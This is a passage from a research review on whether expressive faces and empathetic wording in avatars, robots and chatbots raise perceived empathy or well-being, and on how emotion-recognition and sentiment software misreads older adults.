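Each participant talked to this avatar and to a neutral version about photographs chosen to prompt different emotions. The neutral avatar asked questions, gave neutral answers and showed no expression while it listened. The empathetic avatar changed its facial expression and chose replies that acknowledged the emotion the software had detected. Because both the expressions and the replies differed, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the expressions.

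Participants rated the empathetic avatar as more empathetic towards them (p < .001), better at identifying what they felt (p < .03) and better at reflecting their emotions (p < .02). The researchers acknowledge that its scores were still not especially high. Participants also liked it more and felt more rapport with it, but did not rate the overall quality of the interaction significantly higher.

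The avatar achieved this even though it was not very good at detecting emotions. Its estimates matched participants' reports 69.1% of the time for arousal and 57.3% for valence, where guessing would be right about half the time. If errors on the two were independent, the software got both right only about 40% of the time (0.691 × 0.573). Participants may have been responding to the warmer replies, or they may have taken any reaction as a sign of attention. Accuracy can still matter. In an earlier study of how agents can comfort people, Bickmore and Schulman (2007) found that, on almost all measures, an accurate empathetic response mattered more than giving users greater freedom to express themselves.

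The avatar's empathy scores were lower in negative conversations than in positive ones, and an avatar meant to comfort people would need to do well in the negative ones. Saffaryazdi and colleagues suspect that the software recognised negative emotions poorly and that mirroring sadness, fear or anger may be the wrong response. They suggest trying a compassionate response instead, with a neutral or concerned face.

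With the empathetic avatar, participants' heart rate also varied more from beat to beat, which the researchers interpret as better regulation of emotion. Their skin conductance rose in larger peaks, which indicates arousal. But arousal can be pleasant or unpleasant, and some participants said that empathy from a machine made them nervous. One called it "realistic but weird". The trial by Loveys and colleagues tests more directly whether people feel better after talking to an expressive face.

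### Concern for the user and feelings of the agent's own

An agent's face can express concern for the user or feelings about the agent's own situation. Brave, Nass and Hutchinson (2005), in *Computers that care*, assigned each of 96 people to an agent that showed empathic emotion, emotion about itself, both or neither. People whose agent showed empathic emotion found it more likeable, trustworthy and caring, and felt more supported. Emotion about the agent itself had no such effect.

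This distinction may explain part of what Mishra and colleagues found. Their robot expressed its own reaction to a picture rather than concern for the player. The expressions made the robot seem to understand emotions better, but they didn't make the conversation more enjoyable than a blank face did. The distinction fits this study only loosely, because the player was looking at the same picture and may have felt the same way about it.

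Even emotion directed at the user has to suit the situation. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026), a review of empathetic robots and agents, describes MAX, an agent from 2008 that played a competitive game against people. Players found it odd that MAX cheered when they won. An avatar that smiles at a user who has just beaten it at cards might seem patronising.

The 2005 result dates from when computers that showed concern were unusual. Heyselaar tried to repeat the politeness experiment and failed, which is a reason not to assume that the 2005 effect is still as strong. Later experiments have mostly varied other things, such as the agent's wording or whether its face mirrors the user, so they test the general idea without repeating the original comparison.

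### Does the face matter more than the words?

*Listening and Mirroring* comes closest to weighing the face against the words. Twenty people each had four short conversations with an AI counsellor in virtual reality. In two of them the counsellor used "attuned" wording, which acknowledged the person's feelings and referred to details they had mentioned, and in the other two its wording was neutral and professional. Within each pair, the counsellor mirrored the person's smiles, lowered brows, head tilts and slouching in one conversation and not in the other. Participants then rated it on 12 traits, including warm, responsive and caring. These are the average empathy scores:

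| | No mirroring | Mirroring |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 42.00 | 46.75 |
| Attuned wording | 50.90 | 51.70 |

Attuned wording raised the score by an average of 6.9 points (p = .013), while mirroring raised it by 2.8, which was not statistically significant (p = .273). One participant said that the attuned counsellor "used specific words I used", which made them "feel seen". Mirroring also made the counsellor seem more human, but this effect fell just short of significance (p = .052), and one person found the counsellor's head movement "a bit eerie".

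With twenty people, the difference between the table's two rows could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that mirroring helps most when the words are cold. The mirroring was also limited. It usually came two to four seconds late, and the counsellor had nothing to copy when a participant sat upright with a straight face. When participants lowered their brows, the counsellor lowered its own, but people in conversation rarely return that kind of frown, and a look of concern might have worked better.

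By contrast, according to *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, Yalçın and DiPaola found in 2019 that facial expressions alone were enough for an agent called M-Path to convey affective empathy, and that empathetic wording did not significantly add to it. The two findings may be compatible. Yalçın and DiPaola's result concerns affective empathy, which a face conveys well, while the 12 traits in *Listening and Mirroring* include responsiveness, which depends more on the reply. The language model in the 2026 study could also refer to what the person had just said, which probably gave its words an advantage over M-Path's.

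Words can make a chatbot seem more empathetic without a face, even when they are not part of its reply. *Watching AI Think* (2026) reports an experiment on chatbots that display their "thinking". People rated the chatbot's empathy at 55.6 out of 100 when the displayed thinking was emotionally supportive, and at 45.8 when it displayed no thinking.

### Chatbots and the AI label

Experiments that compare two avatars can show which seems more empathetic, but not how either compares with a person. For text, Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2025; not the group that built Emo-H2A) analysed 155 online conversations in *The Illusion of Empathy*, 96 with a chatbot and 59 between two people. Paid participants read a news article, discussed it with their partner and then rated the conversation. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and were instructed to act like a highly empathetic person.

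People rated chatbots higher than human partners for the quality of the conversation but lower for empathy. They gave humans an average of 5.42 and chatbots 4.04 when asked, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether their partner "had genuine empathy". On other questions, scored from 0 to 4, the gap was wider for affective empathy (2.37 for humans, 1.62 for chatbots) than for cognitive empathy (2.66 and 2.33). How close people felt to their partner did not differ significantly between humans and chatbots. Users can evidently enjoy a conversation with a chatbot and feel close to it without believing that it shares their feelings, so ratings of liking don't reliably measure perceived empathy.

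The word "genuine" may account for some of the gap. Someone who thinks machines have no feelings could give a chatbot a low score however considerate its replies were. Participants could also tell when they were talking to a chatbot, because each of its messages began with "Bot:". But the replies differed too. The researchers had limited the chatbots to one or two sentences per message. When they had GPT-4o rate the transcripts without telling it which speakers were chatbots, it also rated the chatbots as less empathetic. This is weak evidence, since GPT-4o could often identify the chatbots, and its ratings barely correlated with those of the participants. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, they had no group that was unaware of talking to a chatbot, so they could not measure the effect of the label.

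To measure the effect of a label, researchers need to show people the same message with different labels. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), cited by Liu and colleagues, separated who wrote a message from who people thought had written it. Messages written by AI made recipients feel more heard than messages written by humans, but recipients felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI. Labels can also affect behaviour. In a 2020 experiment by Shi and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues also describe, people were less likely to donate to charity when they knew that the agent asking them was a chatbot.

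This may help explain why studies of AI empathy seem to disagree. In a comparison by Ayers and colleagues (2023), health professionals rated a chatbot's answers to medical questions as far more empathetic than doctors'. But they were judging written replies to other people's questions. The person who asked might react differently, especially after learning that a machine had replied. The studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled, by contrast, showed no significant difference.

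An animated avatar's appearance labels it as artificial. Users are unlikely to think a cartoon is human, even if, like E3VA, it never says it is a program. If this label lowers perceived empathy, it will do so whether or not the cartoon smiles. The avatar's expressions would then have to make up for a loss of perceived empathy that their own artificial look helps to cause.

### What the questionnaires measure

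All of these findings rely on questionnaires, and the questions differ more than the shared word "empathy" suggests.

| Study | Example of a question or statement | What else could raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | "I felt a sense of intimacy with the virtual human." | Liking the agent |
| Mishra and colleagues | "The robot felt emotions." | Noticing the expressions |
| Saffaryazdi and colleagues | "DH [the digital human] reflected on my emotions." | Noticing the mirroring |
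| Liu and colleagues | Did the partner have "genuine empathy"? | Believing that the partner is human |

Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024) developed the *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)* to standardise the questions. They asked 30 experts for possible items, used 324 participants to select the best and tested the result on another 396. Users rate the scale's ten statements on a slider from "strongly disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (100). Six concern emotional responsiveness, such as "The system considered my mental state" and "The system sympathized with me." The other four concern understanding and trust, such as "The system understood my needs." The experiment on visible thinking used this scale.

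One of the ten statements in PETS is "The system expressed emotions." An avatar with an expressive face will score higher on this than one with a blank face, even if users feel no better understood. If the face raises that item from 20 to 80 and leaves the other nine unchanged, the average of all ten rises by 6 points, and the average of the six responsiveness items by 10. A researcher could report this as an increase in perceived empathy when users had only noticed that the face moved. Reporting the items separately would show that only one had changed.

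Another statement, "I trusted the system", measures trust, which is usually thought of as a result of empathy. The two parts of the scale also overlap heavily. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a Chinese version on 200 people and compared their answers with those of 200 who had used the English one. The correlation between the two parts was 0.85 in English and 0.94 in Chinese, so many participants may have been rating the system as a whole. A face that makes an avatar more appealing could then also raise its score for "understood my goals".

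Participants in that study watched short videos of someone else using a system, then rated statements about "me" and "my needs". Empathetic systems received similar scores in both languages, but Chinese participants rated two ordinary apps much higher than the English-language group did, by up to 52 points on emotional responsiveness. The researchers offer several possible reasons, including cultural differences in how people use the ends of a scale and differences between the two recruitment panels. Whatever the reason, comparing scores for avatars tested in different countries would be unwise. The researchers also did not check whether PETS scores agree with other measures of empathy.

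RoPE, a separate scale for robots, covers both understanding and response. The HRI Scale Database, in *Robotic perceived empathy (RoPE scale)* (2024), gives it 38% on a checklist of good practice in developing scales. Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *SENSE-7* that research on digital empathy often focuses on simulating human-like inner states and overlooks how much users' perceptions depend on the person and the context. They propose assessing specific behaviours that users can observe.

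Measuring empathy by how much people like an avatar may also underrate one that responds well to sadness. Amadou, Haque and Yumak (2025), in *Effect of Appearance and Animation Realism*, showed 62 people short videos of a realistic virtual woman in neutral, happy, angry and sad scenes. Viewers found her less appealing in the sad and angry scenes. Her words changed with the scene, so her face may not be the cause, but people could plausibly rate an avatar that looks sad at the right moment as less likeable but more understanding.

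Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. The risk is greatest when the same person tries every version of an agent, as in *Listening and Mirroring* and the experiments by Mishra and colleagues and by Saffaryazdi and colleagues. Someone who has talked to both a blank-faced avatar and an animated one can guess the study's purpose fairly easily from a questionnaire about empathy. Park and colleagues reduced this risk by showing each person only one counsellor. Researchers could reduce it further by asking an open question, such as "What was the agent like?", before mentioning empathy, and counting how many people mention the face or say they felt understood.

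Novelty can also raise scores, because people may be impressed the first time they meet a talking face. Much of this effect cancels out when both groups in an experiment meet an unfamiliar avatar, but an expressive face may be more novel than a still one. Conversations of 15 minutes can't show whether the expressive face's advantage lasts. In a longer test by Bickmore and Picard in 2004, 60 people used an agent every day for a month, and half of them had one that behaved in caring ways. After four weeks, these people still saw their agent as significantly more caring than the others saw theirs, and were more willing to continue with it. The impression of being cared for can therefore outlast the first meeting, although the study tested a whole set of caring behaviours, not facial expression alone.

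These experiments provide almost no evidence of how older people would respond. Park and colleagues recruited at a university, nobody in the Auckland study was over 44, and Mishra and colleagues excluded one participant after learning that the person was 65.

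## Do people feel better after talking to an expressive face than to a neutral one?

Users may find an avatar empathetic and still end the conversation as lonely or stressed as they would have after talking to one with a neutral face. In the most thorough attempt to test this, Loveys, Sagar and colleagues (2021) at the University of Auckland randomly assigned 198 adults to talk to one of six versions of the same animated character (*Effects of Emotional Expressiveness of a Female Digital Human*).

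### Six versions of Holly

The character, Holly, appeared on a laptop screen as the head and shoulders of a young woman. Each participant spent 15 minutes alone with her, and the two exchanged answers to 28 questions. The questions began with "What is your name?" and became more intimate, with requests such as "Describe the last time you felt lonely." Psychologists use this exercise because it reliably makes pairs of strangers feel closer.

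Holly had an emotional face, a neutral face or no face (a black screen), and spoke in either an emotional or a neutral voice. A voice actor recorded every sentence of the script twice, once with feeling and once without, so the words were the same in all six versions.

The researchers first watched two pairs of students do the exercise and noted which emotions they showed at each question. They then wrote Holly's answers and labelled each sentence by hand as compassion, joy, fear or sadness. When Holly spoke a sentence, its label triggered the matching expression. Just over half of the 213 statements expressed compassion, and 38.5% expressed joy. Holly's expressions therefore followed the agent's own words, as in the reply-based systems described earlier, but because people had chosen the labels in advance, there were no classifier errors.

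The face did not respond to the participant. While listening, Holly blinked, swayed slightly and kept eye contact, but showed no emotion. The software could mirror users' expressions, but the researchers switched this off to keep the neutral face neutral and to prevent some people from seeing more expression than others, so Holly could not return a smile. Her compassionate looks came at fixed points in the script, whatever the participant had just disclosed.

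The neutral face still blinked, moved its lips and raised its eyebrows during speech. Since the figure and the words were the same, comparing the emotional face with the neutral one comes close to isolating the effect of emotional expression. Comparison with the black screen tests whether having a face helps at all.

### The effect of the face

Participants noticed the emotional face, though the difference was modest. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated Holly's expressiveness at 53.0 with the emotional face, 40.1 with the neutral one, and 55.2 with no face. The question was about Holly as a whole, so people who saw only a black screen presumably judged the voice. If so, the neutral face made Holly seem less expressive than the voice alone, and the emotional expressions only made up for that loss.

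After the conversation, participants rated how lonely, stressed and supported they felt on 100-point scales. They also rated how close they felt to Holly and how caring she seemed. The type of face had no significant overall effect on any of these five ratings. Men's average stress, for example, was 33.1 after the emotional face and 34.4 after the neutral one. Heart rate, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly between the two faces either.

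Loveys and colleagues had also asked about loneliness, stress and support before the conversation, but they compared only the later scores because the groups started out similar. This comparison can show whether one version of Holly left people feeling better than another, but not whether people felt better after talking to Holly than before. Adjusting for each person's starting score would have made small differences between the versions easier to detect.

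The experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a fairly large effect, based on the 2005 experiment by Brave and colleagues. With about 65 people per face, a direct comparison of two faces had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly half a standard deviation, or about 11 points on the loneliness scale. If an expressive face reduced loneliness by five points, the experiment would probably have missed the effect.

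The expressions may also have been too weak. Loveys and colleagues kept them subtle so that they would look natural, and suggest that people may have read the neutral face's raised eyebrows as interest. The clinicians who met Hauck and colleagues' virtual patient also hardly noticed a difference in expression strength. Hauck and colleagues point out that few studies have isolated the strength of an agent's expressions in free conversation, so designers have little evidence on how to make expressions noticeable without making them look exaggerated.

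### The effect of the voice

Holly's voice had clearer effects than her face. Participants rated Holly as more caring with the emotional voice (29.5 against 27.4 on a five-item scale, p = .04), but they felt less supported after hearing it (59.2 against 65.8 out of 100, p = .02). A designer who measured only how caring Holly seemed would have judged the emotional voice better.

Loveys and colleagues suspect that people felt less supported because Holly's voice expressed the emotion in her own lines rather than a response to what they had said. Someone who has just described a lonely evening probably expects the listener to react to that, and delivering the next scripted sentence warmly may make the lack of a reaction more obvious. This would fit the finding by Brave and colleagues that people felt supported when an agent expressed emotion about them, but not when it expressed emotion about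 itself. The experiment did not test this explanation, because Holly did not react to the user in any version.

The emotional voice also raised skin conductance, a sign of arousal. This result is less reliable because equipment or processing errors left usable recordings from only 170 people, and the readings varied much more among those who heard the emotional voice.

A longer and much larger experiment has since tested the voice of a language-model agent. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice, or with an "engaging" voice that was more expressive in intonation and wording. Which one they used had no significant effect on loneliness or on how much they socialised with others, according to the summary by Hamada and Gu (2026) in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational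 AI*. Hamada and Gu conclude that researchers should test a more humanlike voice and a change in users' well-being separately. Faces need the same separate test, even though designers often expect them to convey empathy better than text or a voice can. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) also describes this expectation.

### Women and men

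The face did seem to matter once Loveys and colleagues separated women from men. The differences were between having a face and having none:

| Average after the conversation (0–100) | Women, no face | Women, neutral face | Men, no face | Men, neutral face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 26.7 | 13.6 | 15.8 | 26.9 |
| Stress | 35.0 | 24.1 | 17.6 | 34.4 |

Women were less lonely and less stressed with a neutral face than with a black screen, and men showed the reverse pattern. The interaction between face and gender was significant for both loneliness (p = .008) and stress (p = .003), but only some of the differences within each gender were significant. Women were significantly less lonely with the neutral face than with the black screen (p = .04), but the researchers do not report a significant difference in women's stress. Men were significantly less stressed with the black screen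 than with either the neutral face (p = .01) or the emotional one (p = .02), but the researchers do not report a significant difference in men's loneliness. They therefore overstate their results when they summarize each gender as benefiting on both measures.

The voice also affected women and men differently. Women felt closer to Holly than men did when she had the emotional voice (19.2 against 15.7), and women rated that voice as more caring than the neutral one (30.9 against 27.1). Men felt much more supported by the neutral voice than by the emotional one (68.0 against 56.3).

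The averages reported by Loveys and colleagues do not match their conclusion that the emotional voice made women feel more supported. Women who heard the emotional voice gave an average rating of 62.2. The neutral voice averaged 65.8 across everyone and 68.0 among men, which implies about 64 among women. Women therefore felt roughly equally supported by the two voices. The same calculation shows that men found the two voices about equally caring, although the researchers conclude that men preferred the neutral voice on this measure too.

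Some earlier work makes a gender difference in closeness plausible. Loveys and colleagues cite a study in which women felt closer to a robot that expressed more emotions, while men felt closer to one that expressed fewer. However, the more expressive robot also differed in other ways, such as telling people about itself. In *Listening and Mirroring*, people, particularly women, tended to rate the virtual counsellor as more empathetic the more often it mirrored them. That exploratory analysis involved only 20 people.

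The evidence for the loneliness and stress pattern is weaker. Loveys and colleagues predicted that women would do best with an emotional face and an emotional voice together, and they did not expect a neutral face to do better. They ran 56 tests (eight outcomes, each tested for the effects of face, voice, gender and every combination of them), of which about three would be significant by chance alone. Seven were significant, but none would pass a strict correction for the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about .0009.

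Loneliness was the main outcome, so its result deserves more weight than an isolated finding among the 56. But the researchers registered the trial only after collecting the data, so no public record fixed the main outcome or the analysis in advance. They explain that they had thought of the study as an experiment on computer design, not a clinical trial.

Two of the five authors, Sagar and Zhang, worked at Soul Machines, a company that makes digital humans. Sagar was its chief executive, and the company also supported Loveys's doctorate and hired another author as a consultant. This commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about the advice to give women a digital companion with a face and an emotional voice. It is unlikely to explain the main result, that a neutral face did just as well, because a company that sells expressive faces has little to gain from that finding.

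Holly was also a young woman, and men might have reacted differently to a male character, an older one or one they had chosen themselves. The participants were mostly students, with an average age of 28, so these results are not a good reason to give an 80-year-old widower a black screen.

A face may still make some people uneasy. *Usability Comparison Among Healthy Participants of an Anthropomorphic Digital Human* reports a trial in which people asked either a digital human or a text chatbot about mental health. Six of the 23 who talked to the digital human said they had felt nervous at least some of the time, compared with none of the 19 who used the chatbot. But the systems differed in more than the face, and the groups did not differ significantly in how relaxed or sad they said they felt.

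### What participants said and wrote

The Auckland team also used a program to count pronouns and emotional words in the conversations. Among the 185 people in this analysis, those who talked to a black screen said "I", "me" and "my" more often than those who saw either face. Those who talked to a black screen also used more negative emotional words if the voice was neutral than if it was emotional.

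The team took this as a sign that a face and an emotional voice may improve people's emotional responses. But the counts are hard to interpret. Some studies link frequent use of "I" to depression, but the exercise asked people to talk about themselves, so more "I" could also mean that they opened up more. Someone who answers honestly about the last time they felt lonely will also use negative words. The pronoun result concerns the presence of a face and shows no advantage for the emotional face over the neutral one.

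Loveys, Hiko and colleagues (2022), in *I felt her company*, examined what 197 participants wrote about feeling close to Holly and whether they would turn to such an agent for emotional support. Holly's appearance, rapport-building behaviour and conversational ability all affected closeness, as did the program's errors. Holly sometimes interrupted people or asked them to repeat themselves. These errors were about equally common in all six versions, so they cannot explain the differences between groups, but they may have disrupted the conversation enough to hide a small benefit of her facial expressions. Some people wrote that they valued the privacy of talking to a machine or preferred support from a human, views that better expressions would not change.

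The researchers recommend humanlike facial features, good conversation and error-free software for companion agents, but add that these features need experimental testing. People can say what they liked about an agent, but they can't observe how they would have felt with a different face.

### A face that responds to the user

The result is evidence against the claim that adding mild emotional expressions to an agent's speech is enough to make people feel noticeably better after one conversation. It is much weaker evidence about an avatar that looks concerned while a user describes a bereavement, because Holly showed no expression while users spoke and her script could not adapt to what they said. An avatar whose expressions follow a language model's reply responds to the user at least indirectly.

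Reacting while users talk seems to hold their attention. *A Robot That Listens* (2025) describes a robot that gave small signals of attention based on the sentiment of the user's words. Participants' facial expressions suggested they were more engaged with this robot than with one that did not react (p = .002). In a direct comparison, adding more active listening to these signals did not significantly increase engagement further. These results do not show that anyone felt better, because a person can be engaged in a conversation that upsets them.

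Reactions can also increase tension. In *Alleviating Interview Stress* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 28 people took a mock job interview with a small humanoid robot. Its wording was either supportive or challenging, and its nonverbal feedback was either active or negative. Supportive wording made the interview feel less demanding, but active feedback increased signs of anxiety and tension in participants' faces (p = .048). With about seven people in each of the four groups, this could easily be a chance result. An interviewer's nod may also feel like an assessment in a way that a companion's does not.

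The same company's later software does respond to users. *Comparing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Virtual Human* describes Sam, a Soul Machines character that estimates people's emotions from their speech, language, faces and gestures and reacts with its own expressions. It compares Sam with a human therapist on a video call and with an electronic manual for stress management. Any difference could come from the conversation, the voice or the human contact, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of Sam's expressions.

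### Later experiments

Very few experiments have varied only an agent's facial expression and then measured mood, stress or loneliness, and none appears to have done so with an agent that runs on a language model. Park and colleagues varied the face of such an agent but measured perceived empathy and interaction quality, not well-being. The other experiments each provide part of the missing evidence.

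The closest in design is a two-week trial by Byrne (2025), in *Impact of Conversational and Animation Features of a Mental Health App*. Its participants were 209 American students, with an average age of 20, who used an app that taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. Each designed a "virtual coach" and was asked to use the app every other day. For about half of them, the coach had facial expressions, lip movements and gestures. For the rest, it stayed motionless with a blank face. The trial also varied whether users could talk back to the coach.

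Depression scores fell from 6.35 to 5.5 on average, and stress and rumination fell slightly too. But all three fell about as much with the motionless coach as with the animated one. Byrne found the same when looking only at students with symptoms of depression. There was no group without the app, so we can't tell whether the app caused the improvement.

Students with the animated coach did, however, rate the app much higher than the others did for ease of use and satisfaction (39.9 against 23.4) and for usefulness (32.2 against 22.2). They also rated the arrangement of information much higher (31.0 against 17.3), although everyone had access to the same features. An animated figure can evidently improve people's opinion of the rest of an app without making them less depressed.

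Byrne suggests that the presence of a humanlike coach may be enough for a meaningful connection. The trial can't show this, because every version had a coach. It also can't isolate the effect of facial expression, because the animation included the whole body. But if expressions, gestures and lip movements together had no detectable effect on symptoms over two weeks, there is little reason to expect a large effect from expressions alone in a similar app.

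*A randomised controlled test of emotional attributes of a virtual coach* (Wei, Freeman and Rovira, 2023) isolated the effect of facial expression. In virtual reality, 120 people with a fear of heights had a short consultation with a coach who had a warm or neutral expression and either nodded or did not. A warm face raised the "therapeutic alliance", the bond between patient and therapist, by 7.4 points on a scale from 0 to 68 (p = .001). It did not significantly raise the treatment's credibility or people's hopes of getting better, while nodding raised both.

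Wei and colleagues used these ratings as substitutes for treatment results because a clinical trial of every small change to a coach would be impractical. A good alliance predicts better results in therapy, but it may be partly a sign that the therapy is already working, so raising it with a smile may not improve results. The participants' average age was 44, older than in most of these experiments.

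In *A randomised controlled test in virtual reality*, the same three researchers and a new colleague (Wei, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) sent 122 people prone to paranoid thoughts on a three-minute virtual lift ride with five strangers. The strangers' faces were still or animated, and neutral or positive. Animation reduced paranoid thoughts about the strangers by 102 points on a 600-point scale (p < .001), and positive expressions reduced them by 53 (p = .049). On a second questionnaire, only animation had a significant effect. A moving face may therefore reassure people even when its expression is neutral, which would help explain why Holly's neutral face did no worse than her emotional one. But nobody in the lift held a conversation, and people who are less suspicious of a virtual stranger aren't necessarily in a better mood.

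Two experiments from 2021 found no clear advantage for an emotional agent. Ter Stal, Jongbloed and Tabak (2021), in *Embodied Conversational Agents in eHealth*, gave 63 people an agent whose face and wording were each either happy or neutral. Overall rapport did not differ significantly between the versions. When the face was neutral, happy wording made the agent seem more helpful and enjoyable.

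In *First Impressions Count!* (2021), another 63 people each met an empathic and a neutral virtual therapist, and their emotions improved after both meetings. People who felt strongly about their problem had more rapport with the empathic therapist, while those with milder feelings had more rapport with the neutral one. The therapists' dialogue differed, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the face. But the results suggest that an average across all users can hide a benefit for those in greater distress. Most of Holly's participants were probably not in much distress, since they had come for an experiment.

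An unsuitable expression can make people feel worse, at least for a few minutes. *The uncanny valley effect in embodied conversational agents*, a systematic review, describes a game that the agent always lost. Players became more stressed when the agent showed joy than when it showed sadness.

Deskmate, a program built by Hamada and Gu, makes the missing experiment simpler to run. It adds an animated figure to an existing voice assistant, such as ChatGPT, by analysing the assistant's audio. Participants can use the same assistant with no avatar, a motionless one or one whose mouth moves with the speech. Hamada and Gu have not yet tested whether any of these affects users.

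Deskmate's avatar may change the conversation itself. Someone who sees a friendly figure may talk more openly, and the assistant will then reply differently. The experiment would measure the avatar's total effect, including these changes, which is what a person choosing a companion would want to know. Hamada and Gu warn against trying to remove these changes afterwards by adjusting for how interesting the conversation was, because that would undo the benefit of random assignment. To measure the figure's direct effect, researchers would have to play everyone the same recorded speech. Deskmate also bases its expressions on properties of the sound, such as loudness, so a test of sentiment-driven expressions would need to add emotion labels.

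## How well do agents and older adults read each other's emotions?

For an avatar to comfort an older person, its software has to estimate how the person feels, and the person has to recognise the emotion the avatar's face is meant to show. Either step can fail in ways that experiments with students would not reveal. Developers of emotion-recognition software have little training data from older people, and ageing can change both how people express emotions and how well they recognise them in others.

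### How software reads older people

In *Experimenting with Affective Computing Models in Video Interviews with Spanish-speaking Older Adults*, López Camuñas, Bustos and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of model on two sets of recordings. In the larger set, 78 people aged 65 or over talked about leisure and nutrition with an animated coach operated by a hidden person (a "Wizard of Oz" setup). In the smaller set, 16 people with an average age of 77 talked to a human interviewer about topics such as food, music and books.

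| Model | What it learned from | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Facial expression | Photographs of faces | One of eight expressions |
| Text sentiment | Spanish social media posts | Positive, neutral or negative |
| Smile detection | Videos of celebrities | A smile intensity from 0 to 1 |

Even on standard test material, the facial model was right only 63% of the time and the smile detector 77%.

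For the conversations with the coach, the researchers compared the models' output with labels from human annotators. The facial model's labels matched the annotators' well for happy faces, but it often labelled neutral faces as sad. It had no "pensive" category, so it labelled pensive faces as sad or neutral. The errors on neutral faces matter more for an avatar, since people look neutral for much of a conversation. An avatar that relied on this model might look concerned when someone was only listening.

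The text model tended to make the opposite error, classing negative statements as neutral. An avatar that relied on it might keep a blank face when the woman in the earlier example said her sister wasn't coming.

The text model's performance varied widely by speaker. It agreed with the annotators on 25% of one person's statements and 80% of another's, and on between 40% and 70% for most people. The annotators considered a little over 60% of the speech neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have scored roughly 60%.

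Smiles barely indicated whether speech was positive. Annotators rated 34.0% of the speech as positive when the detector found a smile and 33.3% when it didn't. López Camuñas and colleagues suggest that people often smiled out of courtesy or to show that they were paying attention. Detector errors could also have weakened the link, since the researchers set the smile threshold by looking at webcam footage.

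Some systems combine the face with the words, but this may not solve the problem. Suppose the woman smiles bravely as she talks about her sister. If the system averages her smile and her words, they may cancel out and leave the avatar's face blank. The system could give the words more weight, but the face might be the better guide for a person who understates everything.

People also differed in how expressive they were. Some people's smile scores were often between 0.8 and 1.0, while others' stayed between 0.2 and 0.4. The detector counted only scores above 0.85, so it would have missed nearly every smile from the less expressive group. Comparing each score with the person's own usual range would help, though the system would need several conversations to learn that range.

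The models found more negative speech in the interviews with a human than in the conversations with the animated coach. For example, when the facial model labelled a face as sad, the text model classed 28% of the accompanying speech as negative in the interviews, but less than 10% with the coach. Older people may be more polite to an animated coach, or tell it less. If so, even a perfect classifier would miss some of their distress. But the two sets of conversations also involved different people and topics, and nobody had labelled the interviews by hand to check the models.

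The study does not show that age caused the errors, because it had no younger group for comparison. The text model might do just as badly with young people's speech, since it was trained on written posts. The labels also record what annotators saw and read, not what the participants felt.

Age may contribute to the errors in reading faces. *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets* (Park, Bernstein and colleagues, 2021; not the group that tested the virtual counsellor) examined 92 collections of face images. Only 26% included any information about people's ages, and the researchers found only five that included anyone over 65. A model trained on few older faces could plausibly mistake the lines and folds of a relaxed older face for a frown.

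### Age bias in sentiment analysis

A sentiment program may also react to the mere mention of age. Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, took 121 sentences containing "old", "older" or "oldest" from a community of older bloggers. They made a second version of each with "young", "younger" or "youngest" instead, and ran both versions through 15 sentiment tools popular at the time.

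One of the sentences was "Old age is worth waiting for." Many of the tools worked by adding up a stored score for each word. Suppose that such a tool gives "worth" +1, "old" −1, "young" +1 and every other word 0 (these scores are invented for illustration):

| Sentence | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Old age is worth waiting for." | −1 + 1 = 0 | Neutral |
| "Young age is worth waiting for." | +1 + 1 = +2 | Positive |

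In the first result, the word "old" cancels out the writer's optimism. In another sentence, the writer is upset by what society expects from old people. If "upsets" scores −3, the total is −4 with "old" and −2 with "young", so the label is negative either way. With a tool like this, the bias changes the label only when the rest of the sentence is close to neutral, as it is in much everyday conversation.

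Díaz and colleagues found that tools based on word lists were 66% more likely to score the "young" versions as positive. This effect almost disappeared for tools that had learned from labelled examples (1.66 × 0.59 ≈ 0.98, where 1 means no difference). There was no significant difference in negative scores. When they analysed the tools one by one, 4 of the 15 were significantly more likely to give the "young" versions a positive score.

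A more sensitive test did find bias in a classifier that had learned from examples. The researchers trained it on more than a million tweets labelled automatically by their emoticons. On average, it gave the "young" sentences a 58.7% probability of being positive and the "old" ones 52.0%. When they retrained it without the 13,781 tweets that contained "young" or "old", the averages were 56.7% and 56.1%, which was not a significant difference. The bias had come mostly from this small part of the training data.

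These tools predate current language models, but later classifiers have a similar weakness. For *BTC-SAM*, Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write sentences that differed only in whether they described teenagers, middle-aged people or elderly people. They tested 14 widely downloaded sentiment models and counted a failure whenever the label changed or the score moved by more than 0.2. The models failed in 11% of cases for age, compared with 6% for gender and 21% for disability. The rate for age was 13% on one older set of test sentences and 4% on another, so it depends heavily on the sentences used. These rates don't show which age group the models scored more negatively. Some changes may also be reasonable, since a fall on the stairs is usually more serious for an elderly person than for a teenager.

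Current language models may reflect assumptions about how older people feel. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which 17 models that accept both images and text rated the same images in the role of a young, middle-aged or older person. For most models, the older role produced more "fear" labels and fewer "neutral" ones. Designers often give a companion agent some facts about its user, such as her age. An agent told that its user is 82 may therefore treat her as frightened and offer reassurance she doesn't need. This effect on companion agents is a guess, because the test used images instead of conversation.

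All these tests concern words about age or assumptions about older people. They don't show how accurately a current language model reads what older people say about their own feelings. To test that, researchers would need older and younger people to describe similar experiences and rate how they felt.

### Parkinson's disease and dementia

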